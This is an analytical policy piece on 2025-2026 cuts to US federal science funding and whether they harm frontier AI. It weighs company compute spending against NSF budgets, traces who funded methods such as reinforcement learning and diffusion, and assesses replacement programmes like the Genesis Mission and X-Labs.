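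The August order has since lost its legal basis. On 26 May 2026, in *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit appeals court applied the Supreme Court's reasoning to the California case and held that Lin probably had no power to restore grants just because agencies had ended them by form letter. It upheld her protection for grants that agencies had ended because of the views on diversity expressed in them, since punishing a viewpoint probably violates the First Amendment.

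On 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear the administration's appeal against that second part. The decision protects $150 million in grants, according to Daily Bruin's *Supreme Court will not hear Trump administration’s appeal regarding UC grant suspension* (2026). CalMatters' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies on UC* (2026) gives a figure of roughly $1 billion, which probably includes grants that Lin restored on other grounds.

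The Supreme Court's decision does little to protect UCLA's computing grants, because NSF suspended them over the university's conduct rather than the views in the research. In November 2025, however, in a separate case brought by faculty groups and unions, Lin barred the administration from cutting the university's funding over alleged discrimination without the notice and hearing that civil rights law requires. While that order stands, NSF cannot suspend the grants again just by resending the same letters.

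### The damage from money that came back

NSF's freeze at UCLA lasted 13 days before Lin's order, and some projects lost staff even in that time. One lost two postdocs, and researchers told the court that graduate students were leaving too. Harvard waited about five months for its ruling, and Northwestern nearly eight months for its settlement. Restoring a grant does not bring back a student who has left or moved to another project, and an experiment that stopped halfway may have to start again.

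Any harm the caps did came from universities' fear of losing money. A university with $200 million a year in eligible direct costs and a 55% rate stood to lose $80 million a year. NIH announced its cap while departments were deciding how many PhD students to admit, and each offer commits a department to about five years of support. Some universities cut their intake that spring, although they were also worried about losing the grants themselves.

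At NIH, the effects of uncertainty are hard to separate from those of actual losses. The agency committed its whole grant budget in both FY2025 and FY2026, but many awards came unusually late. It made about 56,600 awards in FY2026, compared with roughly 64,000 in FY2024. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), from the association of US medical schools (AAMC), reports that the disruption led institutions to cut staff and graduate enrolment, but it does not separate the effect of the delays from that of having fewer grants. The number of new and renewed grants, which researchers compete for, fell 19% in FY2025 and then recovered to within 2% of its FY2024 level. If graduate enrolment in biomedicine stays low after that recovery, uncertainty would be a likely reason.

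## The case that the cuts barely touch frontier AI because companies pay for it

Frontier labs raise their own money and pay for their own chips and researchers, so a cut to NSF doesn't directly reduce their budgets. The full argument that the cuts barely affect frontier AI has four premises.

1. Progress at the frontier comes mainly from computing power, data and engineering, and companies buy all three. Evidence against this would be a university or another small group overtaking the labs on little money, or proof that the labs' recent gains came largely from methods academics had published.
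2. Federal grants to academics are tiny beside what companies spend. This would be false if the two sums were of similar size.
3. Labs can hire the people they need from other companies, other countries and other fields. If jobs at the labs stayed empty even as pay rose, that would count heavily against it.
4. Any effect on the supply of researchers comes too late, because AI will be doing the research before the missing graduates would have finished their degrees. This fails if AI takes until well into the 2030s to replace researchers, or if the cuts hurt the labs by some quicker route.

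Company spending may make the cuts unimportant for chips and data centres, but federal grants also train researchers. There are two possible answers to this, and the argument needs only one to be true. Labs may be able to make up for the missing US graduates by hiring elsewhere, or AI may replace researchers before labs run short of them, in which case it matters little whether labs can hire elsewhere.

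Both claims are open to doubt. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 80% in the last year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. Students who started a computing PhD in 2025 will typically finish in 2031, which is too late on some timelines for frontier AI but not on others.

Grants also produce published ideas, which labs can use for free. The word "mainly" in the argument allows for this, because it implies only that ideas from universities matter less than what companies buy.

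### Who makes the argument

Among officials, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has come closest to making this case. In May 2025, while NSF was terminating grants, he said in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the National Academy of Sciences* (Kratsios, 2025) that industry spends over three times as much on research and development as the federal government, and that companies pay for more basic research than the government funds at universities. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, he has also said that the private sector now does most research and development, especially in areas such as AI.

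A year later, Kratsios (2026) wrote in *Science*, a report to the President, that companies spend about $700 billion a year on research and development. He added that private investment in some fields "dwarfs anything federal agencies can match".

But in the same report, Kratsios calls universities essential for training scientists and writes that the growth of company research is "not a sign that the academy has become less important". In the 2025 speech he argued that private money lets federal agencies concentrate on basic research. That argument could justify moving NSF's money away from work that companies would pay for anyway, but it does little to support the administration's request to cut CISE, which funds basic research, by 63%.

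Companies make the narrower claim that they can pay for their own growth. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Amazon's management telling investors "We can fund this plan", referring to its plan to spend about $220 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 and "meaningfully more" in 2027.

Some forecasters also start from private money. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, examines whether labs can raise enough money to keep buying more computing power, or compute. It says that "compute scaling has driven much of the progress in AI so far" and thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. University grants hardly matter to such a forecast because they buy so little of the compute.

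Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing as a plan to have AI improve AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company with that plan has less reason to worry about how many people will finish PhDs in 2031.

### What companies buy and what they build

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), the computing power used to train notable AI models has been doubling about every five months, which works out to about a fivefold increase each year.

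Models improved greatly over the same years, but that alone does not show how much compute contributed. Researchers were also finding better ways to design and train models, and bigger computers make new methods easier to test. Epoch AI's "much of the progress" is about the strongest claim this evidence supports.

In 2024, companies produced nearly 90% of the AI models that Epoch AI considers notable, and universities produced none on their own. In 2025, the latest full year, companies produced 87 of 95, or 91.6%, according to Stanford HAI. Five more were joint work between companies and universities, and one came from a university alone. OpenAI produced 19 of the models, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11.

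Epoch AI picks these models by hand, for reasons such as state-of-the-art performance, historical importance or many citations. The list is incomplete and favours organisations that release many models. It also leaves out professors who publish better training methods without releasing a notable model. The 91.6% is therefore good evidence that companies turn research into leading models, but much weaker evidence about where the research came from.

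One model in Stanford HAI's report is some evidence against the idea that progress needs a company's budget. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Stanford HAI credits careful selection and cleaning of the training data. But OLMo came out months after Grok 4, and matching a known result is usually easier than reaching it first. The evidence would be stronger if a small group's model had beaten the best company models of its day.

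### How much more companies spend

NSF's computing directorate, CISE, had $989 million in FY2024 and $933 million in FY2025. NSF says it spent $965 million on AI across all its directorates in FY2025. The two sums overlap, but either way the NSF figure to compare with company spending is about $1 billion a year.

The capital spending figure below is Fitzgerald's total of what the four companies expect to spend on buildings and equipment that last for years. The other company figures come from Epoch AI.

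| Company spending | Amount | Ratio to NSF's $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, training models, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 4 to 1 |
| Anthropic, all compute and infrastructure, yearly rate in the third quarter of 2026 | About $40 billion | 40 to 1 |
| OpenAI, all compute, 2026 | About $50 billion | 50 to 1 |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, capital spending, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 720–740 to 1 |

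The last ratio is the most striking but the least useful, because Amazon's capital spending includes a lot outside its cloud business and, according to Epoch AI, most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier labs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres had the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. That is about a tenth of Stanford HAI's estimate for the whole world, 17.1 million. The rows also overlap, because Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their compute from companies in the last row.

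The ratios of 40 and 50 to 1 are more relevant, but they still combine spending on research with spending on serving customers. Only the figure for training separates the two. It comes from projections for 2025, in which Epoch AI finds $4.1 billion for training, $2.7 billion for running models and $9.7 billion in total costs. If training still took the same share of Anthropic's compute in late 2026, it would cost about $24 billion a year, or 24 times NSF's $1 billion. Training's share may be lower, since the company now has many more customers.

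Anthropic's $24 billion is about nine times the $2.6 billion a year that all federal agencies together spend on university computing research, and Anthropic is only one of several frontier labs. The premise that grants are tiny beside company spending therefore holds even in this much less favourable comparison.

CISE's FY2026 cut is at most 17%, or about $170 million, which is less than Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in two days.

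Private funding is not guaranteed to keep growing. According to Fitzgerald, the four large companies together had $62 billion left after running costs and capital spending in the year to September 2026, 70% less than a year earlier, and three of them spent more than they took in during the latest quarter. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand.

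The labs' sales make those commitments less alarming than they look. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, nearly twice the $8.9 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue reached a yearly rate of over $40 billion by August, up from $13 billion a year before. A loss of investor confidence could still slow frontier AI far more than anything NSF does. Labs would then have more reason to look for methods that save compute, so university research would probably become more valuable to them.

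### Who invented the methods

A count of notable models credits only the company that trained each one, even if someone else invented the methods. NSF makes this objection in the same document where it asks Congress to cut its AI research by a third, describing its "long and rich history" of AI research as "setting the stage for today’s AI revolution".

Kratsios points out that the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, came from a corporate laboratory, which shows that universities are not the only source of fundamental advances. But the transformer is one invention, and its inventors built on earlier research by other people, some of them at universities. Allen and Taufer, who both work at universities, write that a lack of resources has often led academics to new ideas that others later scaled up.

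Today's spending ratios are also poor evidence of where today's methods came from. Anthropic's 2023 spending on compute and infrastructure was less than half of CISE's 2024 budget. The company's 40 to 1 lead over CISE is therefore at most three years old, while researchers developed many of the methods it uses over decades.

Someone defending the private funding argument could accept all of this history, because methods that are already public will remain available despite the 2025 cuts. The argument depends on where the next methods will come from. Companies now do a lot of their own fundamental research, and Kratsios reports that their spending on basic research has grown quickly over the past two decades and now rivals the federal government's. But that comparison covers every field of science, so it could be true even if universities still produced most of the new ideas in AI.

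If public research benefited AI only after many years, today's cuts could do real damage in the 2040s. A defender who accepts that history would have to argue that the 2040s are too late to matter. The case would then depend entirely on how soon frontier AI advances, and it would make no difference whether companies outspend NSF by four to one or by 700 to one.

### Why spending does not measure dependence

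NSF's $1 billion could be small beside the labs' budgets and still pay for something they need. Kratsios said in his 2025 speech that "total dollars spent has not been a proxy for scientific impact". He was talking about federal budgets for medical research, but if he is right, a company's spending is not a proxy for its contribution to AI either.

Economists sometimes judge how much an input matters by its share of total costs. This works when the buyer pays roughly what the input is worth. Labs pay nothing for published research, so its share of their costs would be zero even if they used it every day.

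Training is also cheap relative to what it may be worth. At about $36,000 each, stipends for the 2,653 computing PhD students who rely mainly on NSF come to about $96 million a year, less than Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in a day. This comparison doesn't show whether the labs could manage without those students.

The better reply to this objection is that the cuts remove only part of public research. The labs could depend heavily on that research and still lose little from a 17% cut, as long as more compute can make up for less research. Suppose a 1% rise in either has the same effect on progress. About 20% more compute would then make up for 17% less research. If compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on it has, the cut would delay progress by about seven weeks, which few people would notice.

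If compute could not replace research at all, however, and a lack of new ideas were the only thing holding AI back, 17% less research could slow progress by up to 17%, no matter how many chips the labs bought. The effect therefore depends heavily on how far labs can use compute in place of research.

There is some evidence that companies can use compute in place of researchers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. These agents write and test software on their own, so OpenAI is using compute for work it would otherwise have to hire people to do. But coding an experiment is different from having the idea for it, and heavier use of agents doesn't measure how much more research gets done. OLMo is evidence that ideas can be hard to replace with hardware, since better data handling made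 up for a very large difference in size, at least on some benchmarks.

Outsiders can't see how the labs train their models, which makes this question harder to settle. In 2025 developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as the amount of training data for several of their largest systems. A lab could be saving billions of dollars in compute by using a method from a university paper, and nobody outside the lab would know.

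## The case that frontier AI rests on publicly funded research

Many university leaders and computing researchers think that frontier labs, despite their money, depend on ideas and graduates that taxpayers paid for years earlier. If they are right, today's company budgets are a poor guide to the harm from the cuts, because companies mostly entered the field after public money had paid for the riskiest work.

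### What the advocates argue

*Keeping the Dream Alive* (Horvitz, Martonosi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a "virtuous cycle" in which federal grants produce ideas and trained people, companies hire the people and build on the ideas, and the resulting products raise new questions for researchers. The article introduces a special issue of the journal Communications of the ACM about federally funded computing research. Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer when he co-wrote it, so the argument doesn't come only from people who depend on grants.

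In *The Innovation Engine*, from the same issue, David Patterson argues that companies would not do this research themselves because they avoid work that might undercut products they already sell. Patterson, a computer architect, worked at the University of California, Berkeley, from 1976 to 2016. He adds that universities publish their results, so a company can use them without meeting the inventors. The British firm Acorn designed the first ARM chip after reading papers on simplified processors from Patterson's group, and almost 300 billion ARM chips have since shipped. Finally, most of a grant goes to students, who cost much less than company engineers and learn to do research even if the project fails.

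MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, made a similar case in May 2026. In *A message from President Kornbluth about funding and the talent pipeline*, she told the university that shrinking basic research would "choke off the flow of future solutions" and reduce the supply of scientists. Federally funded research on MIT's campus had fallen by more than 20% in a year, and she expected about 500 fewer graduate students, not counting the business school. These figures cover every field and don't show how much of the loss falls on AI. The Association of American Universities has also warned that the fall in the number of NSF grants threatens future discoveries.

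University of Chicago computer scientists Willett and Hoffmann (2025) write in *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America's AI superiority* that ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E grew out of university research funded by NSF. They also point to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It needed the Protein Data Bank, a database of protein structures that publicly funded scientists around the world had spent decades working out. A company would have had little reason to pay for all that work and then give the results away, so AlphaFold is one of the best examples for advocates of public funding, even though a company built it.

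### Patterson's thousandfold return

Patterson estimates that the US government spent less than $100 million, adjusted for inflation, on the 11 projects of his career. He is confident that companies' sales of products based substantially on technology from those projects came to much more than $100 billion, and thinks they probably exceeded $1 trillion in today's dollars. The larger figure is about 10,000 times what the government spent. If a tenth of it reached the government as tax, the government would get back about $100 billion, or 1,000 times what it spent.

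The thousandfold figure therefore refers to tax receipts and depends on the larger sales estimate. With $100 billion of sales, the same calculation gives a hundredfold return. Patterson supports the 10% tax share with the ratio of federal revenue to GDP, which is 17% to 18%, and with estimates from three chatbots.

More seriously, Patterson counts all the sales as a result of the grants. Some would have happened anyway, since IBM had an earlier project on simplified processors and several companies had versions of RAID, his group's method of combining cheap disks into reliable storage. He reports both facts himself. Companies also had to spend a great deal of their own money to turn the research into products.

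Patterson's projects could have been an excellent investment even if his estimate is a hundred times too high. If only 1% of the $1,000 billion in sales depended on the grants, the government would still have collected $1 billion in extra tax, ten times what it spent.

However, they are a poor guide to the average grant. Patterson won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and a 2026 review of his article acknowledges that he is "not the average academic". He counts the cost of his six less successful projects, but not that of other professors' failures. Federal agencies spend $2.6 billion a year on university computing research. If that money brought a thousandfold return in tax, each year of grants would yield $2.6 trillion, or about half of everything the federal government collects annually.

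Most of Patterson's five big successes also concern computers in general. Frontier labs benefit from them, particularly from his group's 1990s work on linking ordinary machines into clusters, which helped lay the foundation for modern data centres. But total sales of chips and disks don't measure how much public research contributed to AI. Looking at who paid for particular AI methods is more useful for that.

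### Who paid for five AI methods

The table lists the main funders of important early work on each method. The last column shows the number of years between that work and a major use by a company. These gaps are rough because every method built on earlier work.

| Method | Main funders of the early work | Early work | Major company use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | US Air Force, later also NSF | 1977 | AlphaGo, 2016; ChatGPT, 2022 | 39–45 years |
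| General computing on graphics chips | Defense and Energy Departments, four companies | 2004 | Nvidia's CUDA software, 2007 | 3 years |
| Neural networks that read handwriting | AT&T's Bell Labs | 1989 | Reading bank cheques, 1996 | 7 years |
| Backpropagation | US Navy, a private foundation | 1986 | Reading bank cheques, 1996 | 10 years |
| Diffusion models | US Navy, NSF, private donors | 2015 | DALL-E 2, 2022 | 7 years |

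Public money appears in four of the five rows, but NSF appears in only two, and in one of those it came later.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, without anyone showing it the right answer. Labs use this method to improve chatbots based on people's ratings of the chatbots' replies. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for developing the foundations of reinforcement learning.

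NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award* says that a series of NSF grants made Barto's contributions possible. NSF's *Reinforcement Learning* cites a well-known demonstration from the 1980s, in which a program learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, as an example of research the agency supported. Neither account mentions the Air Force.

Yet the Air Force paid for the start of this research. Harry Klopf, an Air Force scientist, believed that brain cells seek pleasure, and he persuaded it to fund a group at the University of Massachusetts to examine the idea. *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (Barto and Sutton, 1981) reported on the first contract, which ran from September 1977 to August 1980. Charles Anderson, who worked with Barto and Sutton on the pole-balancing program, credited three Air Force contracts and no other funder in his 1986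 dissertation.

NSF overstates its part in starting the research, but it did help to sustain it. Barto (2025), in *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, recalls that NSF grants later supported both Sutton and Anderson as students. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) thanked both NSF and the Air Force for grants to Barto.

This history supports the advocates' broader point about public money. The Air Force asked only for reports, and Barto writes that the first project was so far outside the mainstream that it could only have been supported as basic research. Few researchers cited the work at first. Even public funders sometimes lost interest, and Barto told Axios, in *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025), that at times he could not get funding because his topic was unfashionable.

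Companies and other countries also contributed. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program that learned draughts by playing against itself. When Barto, Sutton and Watkins wrote about learning from delayed rewards in 1989, Sutton worked at the laboratories of the telephone company GTE, and Watkins was in London. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, came from DeepMind, a London company owned by Google.

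### Graphics chips

Frontier labs train their models on chips descended from video game graphics chips. In the early 2000s, programmers had to express any other calculation as a drawing task to run it on a graphics chip. A Stanford group developed Brook, a programming language that removed much of this difficulty.

*Stream Programming Environments* (Hanrahan, 2004) lists the funders of this work as the Defense Department's DARPA, the Energy Department and four companies, including Nvidia. Ian Buck developed Brook for graphics chips as a PhD student. According to his CV, *Ian Andrew Buck*, he then went to Nvidia and managed the team behind CUDA, the software that lets programmers use Nvidia's chips for general computing. Within about three years, a federally supported project had given Nvidia both an idea and the person to develop it.

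Willett and Hoffmann are therefore partly right that federal research created core technologies for Nvidia. But Nvidia was also one of Brook's sponsors, and people who bought video games had paid for the chips. Researchers outside Stanford were studying the subject too. In *A Toolkit for Computation on GPUs*, Buck and Purcell counted more than a dozen papers on using graphics chips for other work, and Buck had spent the summer of 2003 researching it at Microsoft. Something like CUDA would probably have appeared without the federal money, though perhaps later.

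### Neural networks

NSF's *Building the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* says that researchers it funded in the 1980s made a breakthrough with neural networks that recognised handwritten numbers. NSF doesn't name the researchers or the grant. The best-known work of that kind came from Bell Labs, where in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network to read postcodes on US mail. It was an early convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image. By 1996 banks were using a later version to read cheques.

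AT&T paid for that research, although the handwriting samples came from the US Postal Service. Kunihiko Fukushima had developed an earlier network with a similar structure at NHK, Japan's public broadcaster. NSF may have had another group in mind, but its claim is weak evidence that this line of research needed NSF funding.

Bell Labs trained its network with backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's error to calculate how to adjust each connection. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized the method in a 1986 *Nature* paper. They worked at two US universities and thanked the Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation, a private funder.

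In *America's Coming Brain Drain*, former MIT president Rafael Reif lists the neural networks behind generative AI among technologies that came from US research universities. The 1986 paper on backpropagation supports his claim, as does *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (Widrow and Hoff, 1960), which described circuits that learned by adjusting themselves. The US Army, Navy and Air Force paid for that work at Stanford. But Seppo Linnainmaa had already published backpropagation's core calculation in Finland in 1970. Reif's claim leaves out much of the history, including most of what happened after 1986.

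### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can then turn pure noise into a new image step by step. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley introduced the method in 2015 with money from the Office of Naval Research, private foundations and the education charity Khan Academy. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley showed that the method could produce high-quality images. They credited funding from the Navy and the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship Program, and Google provided the computing power.

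OpenAI used diffusion in DALL-E 2 two years later. Willett and Hoffmann's claim that image generators grew out of NSF-funded university research is thus fair, as long as it doesn't imply that NSF paid for most of that research. The NSF support for the 2020 paper was a fellowship to a student who was free to choose the topic, which illustrates why it is hard to judge in advance which grants will matter for AI.

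Stable Diffusion, a rival to DALL-E 2 that anyone could download, grew out of research at German universities, with support from the German government. The start-up Stability AI paid for the computing power to train it.

### Canada, Bell Labs and Google

Canada arguably did the most to sustain research on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, while it was out of fashion. Hinton moved from the United States to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he did not want to depend on American military money. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which gets much of its funding from Canadian governments, supported him. In 2004 it started a programme, which he led, that brought together the few researchers still committed to neural networks.

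In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever won a major image recognition contest with a network they trained on two Nvidia gaming chips. Their win led much of the field to switch to deep learning. Google bought their start-up the following year, and Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI. Sutton also moved to Canada, where he holds a publicly supported AI chair in Alberta.

The 2012 result also depended on American work. The contest used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her team had launched in 2009, and NSF says it supported Li with an award for early-career professors. The students programmed their chips with CUDA, software from the American chipmaker Nvidia. The breakthrough combined Canadian public money with American data and chips, and nobody can say how long it would have taken without any one of them.

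Industry's best counterexample is the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. It was a fundamental advance, and it reached the public in ChatGPT within about five years. Google's record in AI is hard to reconcile with Patterson's claim that the computing research labs of twentieth-century companies "are shadows of their former selves" and that almost all company research is now product development. The claim may be true of Bell Labs, whose parent was a regulated telephone monopoly until 1984 and could fund long-term research.

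Advocates can reply that the transformer relies on attention, which lets a network pick out the most relevant parts of its input. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced its modern form in Montreal in 2014, again with Canadian public money. Advocates can also say that universities trained the transformer's eight inventors, but several of them had studied in Europe or Canada. Both replies are better evidence for public research in general than for American public research.

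### Whether public money was needed then, and is needed now

Advocates often argue that cutting NSF funding will damage AI because public money helped to create it. That conclusion follows only if AI needed public money in the past, the money had to be American, and AI still needs it.

There is good evidence that public money supported the research behind frontier AI. Reinforcement learning is the strongest example, because it had no obvious commercial use for decades and its first backer was a government scientist with an unorthodox theory. Public funders also supported early work on backpropagation and diffusion. These methods might still have appeared without public funding. Several people discovered parts of backpropagation independently, so without the Navy's money it would probably still have come, but later. Convolutional networks also show that a rich company could do the same kind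 of work.

It is much less clear that the money had to come from the United States. Frontier labs can read a paper from Toronto or Munich as easily as one from Berkeley, and they can hire its authors if immigration rules allow. But other countries would have to expand their research a good deal to replace what the US government funds. Researchers also benefit from having many funders. Hinton found support in Canada for work he did not want the US military to fund, and Barto relied on two agencies. If one funder dropped an unfashionable idea, another could pick it up. A US government that concentrates its grants on a few official priorities weakens that protection, even if its total spending stays the same.

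The history is least useful for judging whether AI needs public money now. When the University of Massachusetts hired Barto with Air Force money in 1977, almost no company had a reason to pay for his research. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and they have strong reasons to try anything that might improve their models. NSF provides only roughly 25% of federal support for AI research at US universities, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and American Innovation*, so other agencies could keep many projects going.

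Companies still have less reason to fund ideas that would take decades to pay off or would help their rivals just as much. They are also publishing less about their models. Bell Labs and Google helped the whole field by publishing their work on convolutional networks and the transformer. If a lab now keeps its next important method secret, other labs will have to rediscover it or find something else, and open university research will become more useful to them. Finding out how much they already use that research requires looking at recent methods rather than the history of older ones.

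## The case that other money takes the place of what was cut

The Trump administration says it is changing how the government funds science, with more money for AI and for new kinds of research organisation. It also points out that companies and philanthropists pay for a growing share of research. This money makes up for a lost NSF grant in the supply of AI researchers only if it adds to existing funding and reaches people who are still learning to do research. Most of the federal money comes out of existing budgets, and some of the private money is given as computing credits, which can't pay a student's stipend.

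### Longer, larger and faster awards

In his July 2026 report *Science*, Kratsios argues that federal funding favours established institutions over individual scientists. He wants more support for start-ups, nonprofits and independent research organisations, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). He also thinks traditional peer review disadvantages bold ideas. One remedy is the "golden ticket", which lets a reviewer recommend an unconventional proposal that the rest of the panel might reject.

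NSF took up much of this in September. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, the agency's acting head, Stone (2026), promised more awards of five years or longer, as well as small, quick grants with applications of only a few pages. He also called universities and their laboratories "indispensable".

Longer grants can support about as many students as shorter ones. Suppose NSF has $1.5 billion for grants that each cost $200,000 a year. It can make 2,500 three-year grants or 1,500 five-year grants. The five-year grants go to 1,000 fewer professors, but both options pay for 7,500 grant-years of research and about the same number of research assistants. A five-year grant can also carry a student through most of a PhD, so the administration has a reasonable case for this part of its plan.

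In August 2026 NSF offered just over $1.5 billion through 12 calls for basic research proposals across science and engineering. University researchers can apply, and such grants normally pay for research assistants. But the calls reorganise NSF's core programmes and do not add to its budget.

### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme run by the Energy Department (DOE) to speed up science with AI. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists contributions from more than 15 agencies.

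Published amounts for individual agencies account for about half of the $5 billion. The table draws on AIP, MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* and Skinner (2026), who writes for the innovation policy group SSTI.

| Agency | Commitment | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Over $200 million in FY2026 and $1.3 billion in FY2027 | AI for defence research, including computing for biosecurity |
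| NSF | $583 million, of which $400 million is spread over four years | 20 laboratories that scientists can run remotely, data centres for research, AI datasets |
| Energy Department | $293 million | 278 research projects |
| NASA | Over $100 million over the next few years | AI for space research |

The White House also counts datasets and research facilities as contributions, so some of the remaining $2.5 billion may not be grant money. The largest item in the table, Defense's $1.3 billion, was for a year whose budget Congress had not yet passed.

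Little of the $5 billion pledged for AI in scientific research appears to be new money. Kratsios told the House science committee that it would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). NSF asks researchers to apply to its existing programmes and put "Genesis Mission:" at the start of the proposal's title (NSF, *Unleashing a new age of AI-enabled scientific discovery through the Genesis Mission*). Some qualifying projects need not use AI. NSF would probably have funded some of them anyway.

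Moving money from other sciences to AI could produce more AI researchers, even while science as a whole loses funding. Universities lead 168 of the Energy Department's 278 Genesis Mission projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The department still had to negotiate the awards and could withdraw any of them.

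University teams can usually pay PhD students from such grants, but most of these ones are short. The department offered $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months or $6 million to $15 million for three years, according to Klein (2026), in *DOE Launches $293 Million Genesis Mission for National Science Challenges*. One nuclear energy project is to receive $60 million, which leaves about $233 million for the other 277. If those kept to the advertised sizes, at most 17 of them can be three-year awards. The other 260 or so would run for nine months, and a student who joined one would soon need another source of support. (Skinner writes that the 278 projects will share up to $5 billion, but that is the total for all agencies.)

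According to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, the department chose the 278 from more than 5,000 applications, a success rate below 6%. NSF's success rate was higher, though it had fallen to 19%.

Students on Genesis projects will mostly learn to apply AI to problems in physics, biology or engineering. Frontier labs could hire some of them, but their training differs from a PhD on how to build or understand AI models.

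### X-Labs and the Grand Research Challenges

In May 2026 NSF committed up to $1.5 billion over ten years to X-Labs, which are independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs that work outside traditional institutions. A team first gets up to $1.5 million for nine months of planning. A team that NSF selects for the next phase then gets $10 million to $50 million a year for two to three years, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions*.

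An average of $150 million a year could support between three and 15 teams at those rates, or 750 ordinary grants of $200,000 a year. The idea is smaller than the proposal that helped inspire it. Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggested 25 X-Labs with the same yearly budgets for seven years, AIP reports. That would have cost between $1.75 billion and $8.75 billion.

X-Labs may well do research that universities find difficult, because they can employ full-time engineers and keep a team working on one problem. But they are a poor substitute for grants that train students. NSF wants them to go beyond publications and turn prototypes into platforms that private investors will back. Senior staff must work on the project full-time, which would be hard for a professor who also teaches and supervises a research group. The planning phase was due to start in December 2026,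 so the larger payments can't begin before about September 2027.

Private partners have promised the X-Labs more than $300 million in support, including laboratory space and cleanrooms. The partners include the Sloan Foundation and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, according to Granted's *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026). Granted sells software for writing grant applications.

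Stone also promised a series of Grand Research Challenges, in which NSF would set an ambitious goal and let teams choose how to reach it, but he didn't say how much money they would receive. He wants to make more use of prizes and milestone payments, especially where outside funders will contribute. Prizes favour teams that can pay their own costs until they win, including monthly stipends for PhD students.

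### AI Institutes and graduate fellowships

NSF's AI Institutes are a better match for what was cut. These research centres usually link several universities, and a typical one gets about $20 million over five years. The 29 institutes involve about 1,000 professors, graduate students, postdocs and other staff, according to NSF AIVO, the body that connects them. NSF says the programme's partners have included the Simons Foundation, Capital One and Intel.

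In June 2026 NSF renewed the MIT-led institute for AI and physics with about $24.9 million, nearly a quarter more than before. Granted reports that since 2021 the institute's interdisciplinary PhD programme has awarded 20 doctorates, and that the institute has trained eight postdocs. NSF also renewed an institute for AI and optimisation, with $20 million until 2031, but declined to renew one on trustworthy AI for weather forecasting.

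New groups can't currently apply. The most recent competition covered FY2024 and FY2025, and NSF had not announced another by September 2026. The institutes therefore protect some existing research groups but offer little to a professor elsewhere who has just lost a grant.

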